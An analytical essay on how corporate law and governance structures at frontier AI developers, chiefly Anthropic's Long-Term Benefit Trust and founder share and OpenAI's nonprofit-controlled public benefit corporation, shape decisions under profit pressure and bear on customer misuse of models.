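# Corporate structure, profit pressure and the misuse of frontier AI models

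## What a company's charter and board can control

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need billions of dollars to do so, and much of that money comes from investors who expect a return. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have unusual legal structures meant to put a public mission ahead of those investors. Each company wrote the mission into its founding documents and gave people other than ordinary investors the power to choose directors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces both structures to the same theory, that a developer focused only on profit will make unsafe choices whenever they are more profitable.

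Whether such a structure can hold when investors press for more profit is a separate question from whether it would limit what customers do with the models. A developer might keep its mission intact and still sell to a customer who uses the model for fraud. Another with no stated mission might police its customers strictly because scandals are bad for business. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, which is likely to increase pressure from investors. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the total raised, including private sales of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at more than $107 billion.

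### Charters, boards and duties

A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, is the document it files with a state to incorporate. It defines the company's purpose, the classes of shares it can issue and each class's voting rights. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American corporations, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's General Corporation Law applies to them.

The board of directors has legal power over the business. Stockholders elect the directors but do not manage the company. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. However, a charter can give one class of stock the right to elect some of the directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's charter lets an independent trust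 choose most of the board in this way. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company.

Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and care requires them to read the relevant information before deciding. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, loyalty also rules out breaking the law to make a profit, and directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the regulations that apply to it. Directors owe these duties regardless of who elected them. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that even directors selected by the trust owe fiduciary obligations to stockholders.

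### Whom the directors serve

In an ordinary for-profit corporation, directors work for the financial benefit of the stockholders. They can pay staff generously or spend money on safety, so long as stockholders stand to gain from it eventually.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors serve its stated mission. It can earn money but cannot distribute profits to private individuals. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and under its original charter it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" (quoted in Latsonas, 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*). A nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares, which is a serious handicap in a business with large computing bills. Accountability is also weak because, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out, nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors and have no stockholders to vote them out or sue them.

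A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with obligations beyond those to its stockholders. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. In *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

Section 365 of the General Corporation Law, part of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the company's charter. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI developers' safety practices, Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

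Suppose a new model is ready to sell, but the safety researchers want two more months to test it. The delay would cost stockholders revenue and might spare other people some harm. A PBC's board can delay the release and say openly that it did so for the public's sake. It can also release the model at once, on the grounds that revenue pays for the mission. Section 365 does not rank or weight the three interests.

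Public benefit corporation status permits a board to sacrifice profit more clearly than it requires it to. Israel told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public because of their interest in the public benefit. Directors also satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This low bar protects a board that leans towards profit just as much as one that leans towards safety. Unless the charter provides otherwise, even a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest. Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only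 to its stockholders.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein are harsher, arguing that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure would do little to stop it. They put much more weight on who elects the board. Their criticism seems right about the legal form alone, although the permission it gives directors still has some value to those who want to be cautious. How much depends on how cautious the directors of an ordinary company could be without it.

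### When a court will step in

The board of a Delaware company has wide discretion, because judges seldom second-guess its decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A stockholder who sues has to produce evidence against that presumption, for instance that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision. Otherwise the decision stands if it has any rational business purpose, even if it later proves unwise. The rule exists partly to benefit stockholders, since directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would avoid risks worth taking.

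The best-known limit comes from *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware court decision. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and did not want to make more money from it. eBay owned 28.4% of the company and had launched a competing site. In 2008 the two men adopted a "rights plan", which would issue many new shares almost for free if eBay bought any more stock or if an outsider acquired 15%. They defended the plan as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

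The judge found that they had really wanted to punish eBay for competing, and he cancelled the plan. He also held that even a sincere policy of not maximising the company's value could not have justified the plan, because craigslist was a for-profit corporation with an outside investor.

But in the same opinion the judge accepted that directors may give to charity, raise wages or promote a particular culture, and that under the business judgment rule a court will not question a rational view that such things ultimately benefit stockholders. So the directors of an ordinary corporation can hold back a dangerous model if they can plausibly argue that a disaster would cost the company more than the delay. Their decision is more open to legal challenge if they concede that stockholders will lose and never gain, particularly when they are defending themselves against a takeover. They also have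 much less discretion when they sell control of the company, because a Delaware doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case then requires them to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.

PBC directors are free of that last obligation. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled on this on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the ruling as the first on the fiduciary duties of PBC directors. The company in the case urgently needed $20 million. Two of its lenders offered the money on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and a committee of independent directors accepted. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee had not properly checked the market for a better deal.

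Cook dismissed their claims, reasoning that a duty to get the highest price conflicts with a duty to balance price against other things. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they had complained only about the stockholders' money, not about how the committee weighed other interests. Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery*, notes that Cook left open the possibility that, in a future sale of control, a court might still ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

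The ruling considerably strengthens a PBC board's permission to forgo profit. The board could now reject the highest bidder because it did not trust that bidder with a powerful model, a decision an ordinary board would find much harder to defend. But the ruling does not help anyone who thinks a PBC's board cares too little about its mission, because it protects that board too. Latsonas wrote a month later that Delaware courts had not yet defined what the balance requires. Latsonas overlooked *Drakes Landing*, but is still correct that the courts have not defined how much weight the public benefit must receive.

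### From the charter to the end user

All of this law concerns the people at the top of a company, and several steps separate them from misuse. The words in brackets show whether corporate governance (the charter, the votes and the directors' duties) acts directly on each step.

1. The charter contains the company's purpose and the rules on who elects the directors (direct).
2. The directors take office, and whoever holds the right to elect them can also replace them (direct).
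3. The board appoints the chief executive and other senior officers, and can dismiss them (direct).
4. Executives decide when to release a model, and they approve the usage policy, meaning the rules on what customers may not do with it (direct if the board reserves these decisions for itself, otherwise only through its choice of executives).
5. The company's lawyers and sales staff put the usage policy into a contract, which a large customer may try to renegotiate (indirect).
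6. The customer, perhaps a bank or a government department, builds the model into its own work (outside the company, though the developer can enforce the contract or cut off access).
7. An end user types in a request, often with no direct dealings with the developer at all (outside the company).

Profit pressure most clearly affects the decision about when to release a model. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, whereas more time for testing gives safety researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. A board that cares about the mission can choose more testing, and the board's structure may well determine whether it does.

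The board has much less influence over how customers use a model than over the contracts they sign. It could order that every contract ban, say, mass surveillance of citizens, but it could not make a customer obey. For that, the developer depends on enforcing its contracts and on technical and operational safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or closing abusers' accounts. If it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot stop misuse by closing accounts. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so in practice they will hear about misuse only if staff detect and report it. Their strongest tool is to dismiss the chief executive, which is poorly suited to fixing one clause in one customer's contract.

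### Who controls the leading developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were both PBCs in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026), but different people control them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes two special shares in Anthropic's prospectus. One gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, and the other lets the trust elect a majority of the board. At OpenAI, Latsonas puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and that of employees and other investors at 47%. The OpenAI Foundation holds only the remaining quarter or so, so its control comes from its right to appoint directors, not from its shareholding. OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

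The Future of Life Institute classes Google DeepMind and Meta as ordinary for-profit businesses. The founders of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long controlled those companies through shares with extra votes, but the attempt to tie control to a mission is new to the industry.

| Developer | Legal form in late 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC, privately held | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors |
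| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; the seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary for-profit, part of Google | Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Ordinary for-profit, part of SpaceX | SpaceX, Elon Musk's listed conglomerate |

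A purpose clause lasts only as long as the people who can amend the charter want to keep it. xAI is the clearest example. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, with the stated purpose of making a positive impact on society and the environment. In May 2024 it amended its charter to drop that status and did not announce the change. A year later it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

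## How Anthropic's trust and founder share are meant to protect its mission

Anthropic gave people with no financial stake in the company the right to elect most of its directors, to protect its mission from investors who want more profit. Shortly before its stock market listing, it added another safeguard, a single share that gives its founders a majority in most other stockholder votes.

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that directors have good reason to put stockholders' financial interests first, because they normally depend on stockholders for their seats and often receive part of their pay in stock. Public benefit corporation status doesn't change those incentives, so Anthropic decided to change who elects the directors. It described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder".

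The company also argued that AI needs such a structure more than most industries do. Customers and suppliers can refuse a bad deal, but members of the public harmed by a company's product usually have no contract with it and cannot charge for the harm. Anthropic expects AI to cause unusually large harms of this kind, from national security risks to economic disruption, and thinks the law does not yet deal with them adequately.

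In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman make a similar case, though they are hardly neutral, since they designed the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. By their account, the founders believe safety and profit go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions to management and to make sure, for example, that executives have reason to test a new model for catastrophic risks before rushing it to market.

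This is a good argument about incentives because it only requires directors to care about keeping their seats, not to be unusually virtuous. But it depends on trustees being willing to use their power, and it fails if people with a financial interest can take that power away.

### The trust and the directors it elects

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows to serve a goal rather than manage property for particular people, as ordinary trusts do. Its goal matches the company's. The trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits and no vote on general matters but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic phased this power in. The trust could elect one of five directors in 2023 and four of seven by October 2026.

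The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, lists who held those seven seats shortly before the listing:

- The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.
- Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.
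- Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

With one seat empty, three of the six directors in office owed their seats to the trust and three did not. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so his side would have won if the board had split along those lines. The trust has a majority only of the authorised seats, so the trustees can lose their majority in practice by leaving one seat vacant.

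The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace those directors with people who would.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. People close to the design of Anthropic's trust disagree about whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that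 she thought it could. Hadfield seems right that it is legally possible. The trustees' right to elect directors would be worth much less if nothing they did could ever lead to the chief executive's dismissal.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom hold trust seats. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee, which would otherwise have only independent members. Financial Express reports that the audit and compensation committees have only independent directors.

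### Who the trustees are and what they learn

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees in office in late October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

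The trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions so that they can try to stop those actions through their directors. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An earlier version of the charter required five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. Five days is little time for a handful of people with other jobs to take legal advice, agree on a response and, if necessary, replace directors.

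The trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. However, Morley and colleagues explain that the company may refuse to protect confidential customer information, or if the request would take clearly unreasonable effort. The customer exception is understandable in a business that handles other companies' secrets, but it makes it hard for the trustees to investigate misuse. If they asked what a government department does with Anthropic's models, the company might be entitled to withhold the details.

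### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
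| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes most of the board | No |

Some of Anthropic's most powerful backers, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally converts to Class A and gains a vote. A large investor that is also a supplier can still have influence without a vote, but it cannot use its Class N shares to replace directors.

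The general vote covers mergers, stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, preferred stock investors had their own seat. Now the founder share determines who fills all three seats.

### How the founder share works

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The charter adjusts the number of votes attached to its Class F share so that the share always has 50.1% of the vote. If the Class A holders had 998 votes between them, the founder share would have 1,002. If Anthropic then issued enough new stock to give the Class A holders 1,996 votes, the founder share would have 2,004. Issuing stock therefore does not dilute the founders' control, and nor does selling their own shares.

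Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of them can normally direct it. If every Class A holder supports a proposal to limit military sales but four founders oppose it, the proposal gets 49.9% of the vote and fails. If the founders instead support a merger that every other Class A holder opposes, the merger passes the general stockholder vote.

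Those four people would own only about 6% of the company. According to Financial Express, the seven founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on behalf of others. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders have about 10%. They can vote their Class A shares separately, so if all seven agree, they control roughly 55% of the general vote.

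The seven founders can tie if one of them leaves or abstains. If they do, the founder share (Class F) splits its votes in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. For example, if six founders split three to three over a merger and Class A holders vote 60% in favour, the founder share casts 60% of its votes in favour and the merger passes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that this rule generally applies only if enough Class A holders have voted, and that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders.

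Giving the decision to the public is an unusual way to settle a deadlock, and a lawyer writing in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) remarked that he would not have thought of it. The arrangement also gives the founders a strong reason to settle disputes among themselves.

### Why the founders received it so late

Anthropic added the founder share to its listing plan after submitting its first confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. That draft relied on the trust alone, according to Legal 500. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said the company wanted to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure. By September, Anthropic was asking its existing stockholders to approve the founder share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting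 Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

A listing would expose a gap in the trust's powers, because its Class T share does not vote on mergers or on the three other directors. While Anthropic was private, the people who voted on those matters were mostly founders, staff and investors who had negotiated their stakes. Once the stock traded on Nasdaq, anyone with enough money could buy votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, says the company expects its structure to make it harder to force an unwanted merger, buy shares directly from stockholders through an offer, or campaign to vote out directors.

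Waiting until after the listing to add the founder share would also have been risky. Legal 500 gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet services company whose founders ended up in a Delaware court after they tried to add voting control seven years after its listing. Investors who buy Anthropic's stock after reading about the founder share have less to complain about. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warns in the filing that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of the shares.

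### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees are mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Anthropic included an override clause from the start in case the trust worked badly. Such a clause lets a large majority of stockholders remove mission guardians or change their powers. In 2023 the company said that "failsafe" provisions would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew.

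Morley and colleagues describe two other ways to amend the trust. Both need the agreement of the trustees, along with that of either the stockholders or the company's directors. The option involving the directors expired once the trust could elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees would otherwise have been negotiating with people they had chosen.

Accounts differ on whether and how stockholders can override the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an earlier charter that set the threshold at 85% of the voting power. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. But loops read the charter as amended in September and found no way for other stockholders to override the trustees. The Class T share could be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities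 of several other classes agreed. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic then changed its charter again for the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, stock that gives employees no money and a vote only on certain matters.

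It is not clear that the 85% threshold survived the listing, or whether the founder share would count towards it. These details decide who has the last word over the trust:

| Possible rule | Votes needed to overrule the trust | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the general vote, with the founder share included | Four founders, plus about 70% of Class A votes | Four founders, or holders of just over 30% of Class A votes |
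| 85% of Class A votes only | 85 of every 100 Class A votes | Holders of more than 15% of Class A votes |
| Founders and employees together | Four founders, plus the required majority of Class E votes | Four founders, or enough employees |
| Conversion of the Class T share, as in the September charter | The trustees, plus supermajorities of several classes | The trustees |

The 70% figure follows from the founders' fixed weight. Their share supplies 50.1 percentage points, so the remaining 34.9 needed would have to come from the 49.9 points held by Class A. If four founders refused, the Class A holders could reach at most 49.9%, far below the threshold, so outside investors could not abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. If the rule counted only Class A votes, a nearly unanimous vote would let them do so.

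Mowshowitz's reading deserves more weight than the older figure because he based it on the prospectus. If he is right, outside investors cannot overrule the trust, which protects the company against profit pressure from the stock market. The danger would come from inside the company, where four founders and a large enough group of employees could overrule the trustees, who might be the only people at the top with no financial interest in the outcome. Employees often own stock in their company, and their savings may depend on its price. At OpenAI, staff with valuable equity joined the campaign that brought Altman back.

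On the other hand, employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might refuse to help the founders abandon it. Their votes could then protect the trust from the founders. How well this works depends on how large a majority the rule requires and who works at Anthropic when someone uses it.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founder share has no expiry date, but it lasts only while enough founders remain. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day countdown begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders then decide general votes alone, while the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board.

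At that point the board becomes staggered. The Standard reports that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Many companies once used this structure to deter hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

A board of seven might be divided into groups of two, two and three directors. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock could not replace all three ordinary directors at once unless they were in the same group, and the trust would still choose the other four. If the Class T share also no longer existed, the buyer would normally need two annual elections to win a majority of the board. The delay would give the company time to look for another buyer or persuade stockholders to change their minds, but it would not stop a buyer who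 was willing to wait.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. These provisions would be a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because Delaware law gives directors so much freedom to balance that purpose against profit.

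### Objections to the design

Critics have complained about secrecy since the trust's early days. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because it had not published the terms. In October 2026 loops was still asking for the trust agreement and for a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was that the trust was an experiment, which it might need to change and was not yet ready to recommend to others. That is a fair reason to include an override clause, but not to keep its terms secret. The prospectus has since partly answered the complaint by setting out the trust's power over the board for investors.

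Another worry is that the trustees choose each other, so the group can drift away from its purpose with nobody to correct it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see the same weakness in nonprofit boards. Morley and colleagues reply that one-year terms force the trustees to re-evaluate each other often, and that the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust. The agreement does not give members of the public this right. Most of those who can sue would gain from higher profits, so they seem more likely to sue a trustee for being too cautious than for being too lax.

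The trustees' backgrounds raise a related problem. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The four in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Such trustees may be very good at spotting a badly run company, but they are less obviously able to recognise a dangerous model if the company's own researchers disagree about it.

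The trust has also been slow to fill seats. Kreps left the board in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, while Anthropic was preparing for the largest change in its ownership since its founding. Anthropic argued in 2023 for handing over power gradually, saying that young companies often work best with simple governance and need more checks as their effects on society grow. That explains why the trust began with one seat, but not why it left its fourth seat empty for months after gaining the right to fill it.

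The most serious objection is that the founder share moves power from disinterested trustees to people who run the company and own about 10% of it. Anthropic replies that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2% without reducing their votes. This would weaken their financial motive considerably, although 2% of a company this valuable would still be worth a great deal of money.

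The pledge does not make the founders answerable to anyone, and a founder can endanger the mission for reasons other than money, such as a belief that the company must beat less careful rivals. If four of them decided that the mission required faster growth, outside investors could not vote to stop them. The trustees could still resist through the board if they had filled all four of their seats and the founders had not persuaded enough employees to help overrule them.

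## How OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to keep control

The company and some of its stockholders can enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust in court, but the public can't. OpenAI's structure gives the public a representative, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, and state attorneys general supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

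Supporters of nonprofit control argue that a company can take investors' money without letting investors decide what the money is for. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff, describes the original structure as a way to "harness market forces without allowing those forces to overwhelm its charitable purpose". Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit Foundation and the company, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation's large stake in the business lets it spend more on good causes as the business succeeds.

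Attorneys general have one clear advantage over stockholders as enforcers, because they gain nothing when the company's profits rise. But they supervise the charity rather than the business, so their influence depends on how much of the business the charity controls, and OpenAI gave up some of that control in 2025.

### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled in a letter published by OpenAI (2025) that the founders had no products or business model in mind. They did not foresee needing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

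In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited liability company (LLC) managed by the nonprofit, to raise money from investors. Microsoft put in its first $1 billion that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. According to a later letter from Not For Private Gain, the LLC's operating agreement required its directors to put the charitable mission above everything else, so on paper no amount of profit could justify sacrificing the mission.

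### How the profit cap worked

Investors in the LLC could earn only a limited return, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, put the cap at 100 times the capital invested. If an investor put in $10 million and the stake earned $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion.

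The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which its leaders thought possible. Altman once said that a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should have that value. The cap also gave investors less reason to push for extreme growth, since they would not receive profits above the cap.

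Altman argued in 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there are many strong competitors. Obsolete doubts this explanation, because investors would have little reason to fight a cap they never expected to reach.

In place of the cap, the nonprofit received ordinary stock. Whether this was a good trade depends on how large OpenAI becomes:

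- **At about $500 billion**, the company's approximate value in October 2025, the nonprofit's new 26% stake was worth $130 billion. Its old stake was reportedly about 2%, or $10 billion, if no investor had yet reached the cap.
- **At $30.9 trillion**, a figure that Obsolete derives from an economist's estimates of what AGI could be worth, a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of the total, and Microsoft less than 1%.

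The nonprofit is therefore much better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, and much worse off if it succeeds on the scale the cap's designers had in mind. These comparisons are rough, because OpenAI has not published the details of its caps and because new share issues dilute the Foundation's 26% stake. If all the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 came from new shares, the stake fell to about 22%.

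The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that it pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the further the price exceeds that level. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. This concern is reasonable, but the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so releasing one model two months early would hardly affect it. The 26% stake matters more, because the Foundation loses money for its charitable work whenever caution lowers the value of the business. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no financial interest in the company they oversee.

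### The recapitalisation of October 2025

By 2024, some investors were demanding ordinary shares. According to the Fletcher School, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion late that year on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit business without caps on investors' returns. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's control. Zingales disagreed, arguing that a cap of 100 times the investment was no real obstacle to raising funds.

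In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its nonprofit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were reviewing the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

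The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI turned the LLC into OpenAI Group PBC, replaced capped stakes with ordinary stock and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain compared the result with the old structure and with the abandoned proposal:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
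| Nonprofit's control of the business | Manages it | None beyond a minority stockholder's rights | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | A reported $30 billion stake | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Special control over AGI | Yes | None | None |

The last row shows that the nonprofit's board has lost considerable control over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, and the board decided when OpenAI had reached it. The board could therefore have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. Now an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration that AGI has arrived, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights until 2032 even if AGI arrives before then.

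### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI made 20 commitments in return for the two attorneys general not objecting. These commitments appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's office (2025) and in a similar statement from Delaware.

The Foundation holds special Class N stock, unrelated to Anthropic's shares of the same name, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It shares the power to remove them with the other stockholders. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds stockholder vote can dismiss a director, although the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. In October 2025 those stockholders owned 74% of the company, so about nine-tenths of their shares would have had to vote together to remove a director without the Foundation's support. The threat of removal could put pressure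 on a cautious director, but the Foundation would choose any replacement.

The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation, and any change to it needs the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must also approve a sale of the company, the creation of most new stock that carries a vote on directors, and changes that would particularly harm its Class N rights. Fortune (2026) found that the nonprofit had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 form dropped all references to safety. However, the directors' duties come from the certificate of incorporation, not from these filings.

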